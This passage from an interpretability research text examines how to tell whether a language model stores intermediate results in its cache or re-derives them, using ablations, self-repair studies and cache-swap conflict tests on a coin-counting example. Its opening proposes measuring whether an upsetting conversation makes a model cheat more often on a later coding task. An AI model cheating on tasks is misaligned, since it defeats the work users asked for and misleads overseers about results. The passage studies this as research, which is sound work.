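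The second row would leave open whether the neutral turns contain a stored emotion or a stored fact, such as "this user was abusive", from which the model infers the emotion when it reaches the coding task. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) raises a similar question about the emotion vectors themselves, with the rival hypothesis that they reflect the model's representation of the situation, of which emotion is only one part. To distinguish a stored emotion from a stored fact, we could ask the model, in a copy of the blocked conversation, what happened before the gardening. If it cheats more often but can't say what happened, a stored emotion becomes more plausible. Similarly, Afendulev and colleagues found that models with only the recurrent state answered in the right language but couldn't retrieve facts.

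The size of the effect determines how many conversations we need. If the model cheats in 50% of 200 conversations after the upsetting version and 30% of 200 after the calm one, the standard error of the difference is about 4.8 percentage points, so the 20-point gap would be easy to detect. A real exchange may have a much smaller effect than adding the "desperate" vector throughout, especially since that vector became less active in Claude as soon as the problem went away. It would therefore make sense to start with no neutral turns and add them until the effect disappears.

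A two-armed bandit, a game of repeated choices between two options with unknown payoffs, could serve as a simpler second measure. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) cites earlier work in which inducing anxiety made models explore more in this game. That earlier work is closer to the proposed test in one respect, because the anxiety came from a prompt and not from an added vector.

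Researchers outside Anthropic could run the experiment on an open model. In Hollowell's replication, the main axis of the emotion vectors in Gemma correlated 0.72 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, compared with 0.81 in Claude. But Hollowell used a base model and replicated the structure of the vectors, not their effects on behaviour. Anyone using Gemma's conversational version would first have to check that the vectors change the model's choices.

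The same conversations could also test for a continuously active emotion. We would block the exchange and the first nine neutral turns, leaving only the opening and the last gardening turn visible to the coding task. If the model still cheated more often after the upsetting version, its emotional state, or the information needed to rebuild it, must have reached that last turn. We could then repeat the test with a different gardening turn visible each time. If the emotion is continuously active, the model should still cheat more often whichever turn we leave visible, but if the emotion is stored in one place, this should happen only when that place is visible.

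## What do survival and loss after ablation prove?

Suppose we block attention to Tara's first sentence just before the question. If the model still answers 12, we need further tests before concluding that it had stored the number. We also need them before concluding from a different answer that the model normally subtracts when asked.

### If the answer survives

A right answer may be a guess. A model could not have learned in training how many coins Tara has, but small numbers such as 12 are common in puzzles. If the question is about a real person or company, the model may have learned the answer in training. The remaining text may also give the answer away. For example, a later sentence might mention "her dozen coins", which a search for "12" would miss.

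A restart without the source measures how much accuracy comes from guesses, world knowledge and paraphrases combined, because these work as well after a restart as before it. Only the difference in accuracy between the kept cache and the restart is evidence that the kept entries matter.

Even that difference doesn't show that a carrier holds the 12, because the carrier may instead hold copies of 17 and 5. If the model can't answer when asked how many coins Tara had at the start but still answers 12 to the original question, it probably kept the result without the evidence.

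Li used a stricter control for decisions about customer requests. Two prompts gave the customer the same role but differed in one term of the rule, so the model should grant the request in one case and escalate it in the other. Moving the cache entries after that term from one run to the other reproduced 99.8 to 100.9% of the change in the decision. Replacing only the entries of the changed term reproduced less than 1%. The later entries therefore held more than a copy of the role. They could still have held a copy of the changed term, which the model compared with the role when it decided.

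Survival is also weak evidence of what the model does when it can access everything, because the model may be using a method it falls back on only when context is missing. In Li's experiments, the same model changed its method depending on whether it reasoned before answering. With the field-only cache, which combines a field's new value with the old later entries, Qwen3-8B kept to the old decision when it answered immediately. When it reasoned in writing first, it switched to the new one, apparently because the reasoning let it read the field again. In one recorded case this took 926 tokens of reasoning, compared with 249 in a clean run. An experiment that allows only immediate answers may therefore overstate how much a model relies on stored results in ordinary use.

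### If the answer is lost

The model may already have stored the 12 at "5" or at the full stop, both in the first sentence, so blocking that sentence may hide the stored result as well as the evidence. The loss could then be mistaken for a sign of re-derivation.

Blocking attention in only some layers can help distinguish a finished result from raw numbers. If the question's tokens fetch 17 and 5, the model needs enough layers above that point to subtract them, whereas a finished 12 only has to reach the output. We would first find the latest layer at which the model can fetch the raw numbers and still answer correctly. We block all attention to "17" while the model reads the rest of the story, so that no position in the cache has combined the two numbers. At the question, we let the model attend to the first sentence, but only from a chosen layer upwards. It might succeed with access from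 layer 20 upwards but fail with access only from layer 21.

We then repeat the test with an ordinary cache, again hiding everything between the first sentence and the question. If the model still answers 12 when it can access the first sentence only from layer 24 onward, that sentence's cache entries must hold something closer to the answer than the two numbers. If it fails, the result is less informative, because the heads that normally retrieve such a result may all be in lower layers.

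The block may also have damaged computation unrelated to the coins, for instance through the softmax, the attention sinks or the positions. Zhou and colleagues hid outdated records in long histories of changing facts, and Qwen3.8-27B got 43 questions wrong that it had answered correctly with everything visible. In 37 of these cases, it went on checking records until it reached the limit of 1,024 tokens, and 27 of the 37 responses had already mentioned the right answer. When the researchers deleted the old records and recomputed the rest, the model answered 25 of those 27 correctly, so it had still had the information it needed, but the block had kept it from finishing its search.

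Some information may also remain in a form that the model can't use to answer the question. DeLise and Cromelin make this point about the secret codes their models failed to retrieve. A failed test therefore supports only the verdict Eftekharizadeh calls "not established", and only for the positions, layers and type of intervention tested.

Loss is better evidence for re-derivation if the model also succeeds in the opposite condition, where the carriers contain nothing from the source but the question can attend to the source. Success there shows that the model can work out the answer when asked, but not whether it does so in an ordinary run.

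### When other parts of the model compensate

Removing one part of a model can change what the other parts contribute. Researchers call this self-repair when the change makes up for some of the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer during factual recall, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without randomly switching off parts of the network, a practice that could teach a model to keep backups.

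Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single attention heads and the full range of pretraining text. They found self-repair in many later layers of several models, but it was imperfect and noisy, and its size varied from head to head.

Compensation can come from a head that was already active before the ablation, rather than from a backup that activates afterwards. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a head in GPT-2 Small that lowers a token's score if earlier components already predict it and it appears earlier in the text. Suppose a copying head adds 5 points to the score for "12" and the suppressing head subtracts 2, for a total of 3. If we remove the copying head, there is nothing left to suppress, so the total falls to 0 and we measure an effect of 3 for a head that contributed 5. This mechanism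 explained 39% of the self-repair in one narrow task.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much self-repair works this way. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then changed the signal from these neurons gradually instead of deleting it. Let $a$ be a neuron's activation on one statement, and $m$ the midpoint between $a$ and its activation on a matching statement with the opposite truth value. The researchers set the neuron to

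$$a(\lambda) = m + \lambda\,(a - m)$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron has its normal value, at 0 it carries no information about which statement the model read, and at −1 it has the value for the opposite statement. Over this range, the contribution of a later component $r$ was close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The researchers tested 81 later components, and 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero. In 52 of these, the slope was negative, so the component opposed the main neurons, and opposed them less as their signal weakened. A backup that switched on only after a failure would stay flat at first and then rise. The researchers also fitted the lines at three values of $\lambda$ and used them to predict each component's response at the values in between, with a typical error of 9% of the component's range.

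Setting an activation to zero may not remove its information, as the same scale shows. Suppose a neuron has a value of 5 for a true statement and 3 for its false counterpart, so the midpoint is 4. Zero then corresponds to $\lambda = -4$ for the true statement, a much stronger signal for "false" than a false statement would normally produce. Zeroing a cached value at "17" could have a similar effect. However, Ahmad and colleagues tested only one task, with a one-word answer, so it is unclear how far their straight lines apply to longer texts.

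Removing components one at a time can miss the ones that compensate for a loss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examines eight known backup heads in GPT-2 Small. It ranks heads by importance and measures how often a backup ranks above another head, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. Backups ranked higher 60% of the time when importance was measured by the effect of removing each head from the intact model, and 94% of the time when it was measured by how much that effect grew after the three main heads were removed.

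Self-repair could hide a model's reliance on either route to Tara's 12. The model may normally fetch a stored 12 from the second "Tara", but if we erase that entry, other heads may fetch 17 and 5 so that later layers can subtract them. The answer would survive, and the stored 12 would look unimportant. Similarly, a model that normally goes back to the evidence may use a carrier when we block the source. The self-repair studies didn't test for switches between stored results and evidence, so we don't know how common they are. The four-condition design can show that both routes work, but we need a test with both routes open to find out which one the model normally uses.

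### Restoring one carrier at a time

To find out which carriers matter, we can start from a cache whose later entries contain nothing from the source, then restore the original entries at one position at a time. If restoring the second "Tara" brings back the 12 and restoring "harbour" doesn't, the second "Tara" is a sufficient carrier. If two carriers are each sufficient, this method identifies both. Removing them one at a time would make both look unnecessary, because the other would still supply the 12.

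A successful restoration shows where information can affect the answer, but not where the model computed it. *Contiguity, Not Importance* (Mao, Mackey and Lin, 2026) demonstrates the difference with texts of about 5,000 tokens. One record gave a subject's alias, and the next gave a value for each of two aliases. The researchers changed the subject's alias, which changed the right value but not the table of values. They updated the cache entries of the changed alias and then repaired some of the later entries, which still reflected the old alias.

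They chose eight later positions with large effects on the answer and repaired them in two ways:

| Repair of the same eight positions | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the entries from a clean run | 92% | 95% | 97% |
| Recompute them in the old cache | 21% | 1% | 1% |

The percentages show how far the model's preference moved from the old answer to the new one. A copied entry can contain information gathered from many correct positions in the clean run, while a recomputed entry has to gather it from the surrounding old entries, which still point to the old answer. When the researchers recomputed 32 positions in a row, starting just after the change, the preference moved 94 to 101% of the way to the new answer. In Tara's story, restoring "harbour" might bring back the answer only because it contained the 12 copied from the second "Tara".

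Restoring a single entry can also make a carrier look less useful than it is. *Where Should a KV-Cache Repair Budget Go?* (2026) studies caches that combine passages the model processed separately. Inserting the correct entries for one passage helped more when the passages before it also had their correct entries. So if no single position brings back the 12, we should restore neighbouring positions together before concluding that none of them matters.

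### When the carrier contradicts the text

A conflict test leaves both routes open but makes them lead to different answers. We keep Tara's first sentence, with 17 and 5, so the visible text implies 12. We then run a second story in which Tara had 11 coins and gave away 2, which leaves 9. We take the second run's cache entries, from the second "Tara" up to the question, and copy them into the original run. Then we let the model process the question.

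It helps to choose numbers for which every combination gives a different answer:

| Answer | Where the information probably came from |
|---|---|
| 12 | The visible 17 and 5, or a 12 stored in the first sentence |
| 9 | The carriers, as a stored 9 or as copies of 11 and 2 |
| 6 | 11 from the carriers and 5 from the visible text |
| 15 | 17 from the visible text and 2 from the carriers |

An answer of 9 is stronger evidence than survival under a block, because the model used the carriers even though it could still access the evidence. But the carriers could hold either the 9 itself or copies of both 11 and 2. An answer of 6 or 15 would suggest that the carriers hold numbers that the model has not yet subtracted, though the swap may also have caused an arithmetic mistake.

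An answer of 12 suggests that the model re-derived it, but the original 12 may still be in the cache at "5" or the full stop, which we didn't replace. To check this, we could also replace the upper-layer entries at those two positions, where a finished result is most likely to be, and leave the numbers readable in the lower layers.

If the model sometimes answers 9 and sometimes 12, it may use different routes for different stories, or it may use both every time. The proportion of answers doesn't measure how much each route contributes. Imagine that the evidence adds 3 to the score for 12 and the carriers add 2 to the score for 9, with no other difference between them. The carriers supply 40% of the total, but the probability of 9, as a share of the two answers, is

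$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+e^3} = \frac{1}{1+e} \approx 27\%$$

If the model always outputs the most likely token, it will answer 12 every time and we will miss the carriers' contribution, so we should compare the scores as well as the answers. Li found a mixed case in Llama-3.1-70B, where a fact was part of a longer document about a user. Updating only the fact's entries reproduced 55% of the change in the decision, and also recomputing 16 later positions raised this to 84%.

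Several controls are necessary before we can interpret any of these answers:

- Copying entries from an identical run should change nothing. If it does, the software has a mistake.
- A second story with the same answer, such as 18 minus 6, shows how much a swap disturbs the model when the stored result stays the same. Eftekharizadeh recommends separating this general effect from the part that depends on the information, and checking that both swaps change the activations by similar amounts.
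- With the first sentence blocked, the copied carriers should produce 9. If they don't, an answer of 12 in the main test is no evidence against storage.
- Reversing the stories, so that the text implies 9 and the carriers imply 12, removes any preference the model has for one number.

In published tests of this kind, models mostly followed the later entries when the answer required a rule or a second step. When Li updated only the field that should decide the outcome, Llama-3.1-8B's decision hardly moved, and even Mistral-7B's moved only 14% of the way. Li reports that this pattern is weaker when the question asks for the field's value. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, updating only the changed text recovered 98 to 100% of the new answer when the question asked for it directly. When the question required the table of values, updating the text and 32 random later positions recovered at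 most 8%. These models therefore used stored information for some questions and read the source for others.

A conflict test can also fail even when a probe finds the intermediate result. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) found that probes could read the digits that Olmo-3-7B carries between columns in long additions from its activations. But when Dalton replaced the activations just before the model calculated a column with those from a sum with the opposite carry, the model never gave the predicted answer in 64 pairs. The model may not use the information that the probe found, or the swap may have missed some of the positions that hold it. The original digits also stayed in the prompt, so the model could have recomputed the carry.

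### When the new carrier arrives too late

A swap may also fail because later positions have already used the old carrier. An experiment on looped transformers shows this clearly. These models apply the same block of layers many times, so the vector at every position can change from one loop to the next. In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the team that studied cache updates) trained small looped models to simulate a simple machine. Each input moves the machine from one state to another and produces an output. The model receives the rules, the starting state and 32 inputs. Its answer for input 16 first appears in loop 16, its answer for input 17 in loop 17, and so on.

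The researchers took two runs with the same machine and the same later inputs, but with the machine in different states after input 16. They copied the vector at position 16 from one run, the source run, into the other. When they did this in loop 16, position 17 usually gave the source run's next answer. When they inserted the same vector in loop 20, it had no effect in models trained to answer correctly at every position.

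They then tested whether position 17 had moved on too far to use the new information. In loop 20, they returned its vector to the value it had in loop 16 of its own run, before its answer had appeared. This reset added nothing from the source run, and all other positions kept their loop-20 vectors. After one more loop, they checked how often position 17 matched the source run:

| | Position 17 unchanged | Position 17 reset |
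|---|---|---|
| Position 16 unchanged | 0.0% | 26.2% |
| Position 16 replaced with the loop-16 vector | 0.0% | 94.6% |

The interaction between the two changes is

$$94.6 - 0.0 - 26.2 + 0.0 = 68.4 \text{ percentage points}$$

In six other models, trained only to give the last answer, the interaction was 70.3 points. The new information therefore had its full effect only when the position that used it was ready for it. A reset alone disrupted the model so much that most of its answers matched neither run, so the 26.2% after that reset doesn't mean that it transferred information.

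The loop from which the researchers took the inserted vector also mattered. When they took it from loop 20 of the source run instead of loop 16, the model's output layer could still decode the correct state from it every time. But inserting it along with the reset produced a match in only 26.3% of cases, almost the same as the reset alone. A probe would have found the state in this vector, although the next position couldn't use it.

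These models are tiny, and the experiment doesn't show what they need in an ordinary run. In a normal transformer, earlier vectors don't keep changing, but a swap can still come too late. If we replace the second "Tara" after the model has processed "How many coins does Tara have", the model may already have copied the original 12 into the vectors for those words. We would have to recompute those vectors after the swap, which would serve the same purpose as resetting position 17. A swap in only the upper layers could fail for a similar reason if the question's attention heads retrieve the answer in lower layers.

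### Stored in part and finished on demand

A model may store part of a calculation and do the rest when asked. Suppose the question is "If Tara now finds 20 coins, how many will she have?" The model can't add the 20 before it reads the question, but it may have already subtracted 5 from 17, leaving 12. With the original carriers, the answer is 32. If the answer changes to 29 when we insert carriers that imply 9, the model probably used a stored 9 and added 20 after reading the question.

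The model would then have stored part of the work and re-derived the rest, so we have to ask about each step separately. The same is true of the boxes, where CodeLlama marked an object as removed while reading but worked out a box's contents only when asked. In longer problems, the stored part could range from a copy of one number to everything except the last step, so the hypotheses differ only in degree.

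The table below lists the main outcomes for Tara's story. In the conflict tests, the visible text implies 12 and the carriers imply 9.

| Outcome | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The answer survives a block on the source and also a restart | Neither hypothesis | A guess, world knowledge or a copy in the remaining text |
| The answer survives a block but not a restart | The carriers can supply what the model needs | They may hold only the evidence, and the intact model may normally use the source |
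| The answer survives a block, but the model can't say how many coins Tara had at first | A stored result | The carriers may hold the starting number in a form that the model can't use for this question |
| The answer is lost under a block, but the model succeeds with uninformative carriers | Re-derivation | A result stored in the source's own entries, damage from the block, or information that the model can't use |
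| The answer returns when the question can attend only to the last token of the source | Storage at that token | The token may hold copies of both numbers |
| The answer survives the loss of either route but not of both | Two routes that can replace each other | Self-repair may hide which one the model normally uses |
| A conflict test gives 9 | Storage in the carriers | Copies of 11 and 2 that the model subtracts on demand |
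| A conflict test gives 12 | Re-derivation | Another stored 12, or a swap that missed the right positions or came too late |
| A conflict test gives some answers of 9 and some of 12 | Use of both routes, or of different routes in different stories | General disturbance from the swap |
| A conflict test gives 6 or 15 | Copied evidence and a calculation on demand | An arithmetic mistake caused by the swap |
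| The question adds 20 coins and the carriers change the answer from 32 to 29 | A partial result that the model stores and finishes on demand | Copies of 11 and 2, with the whole calculation done on demand |
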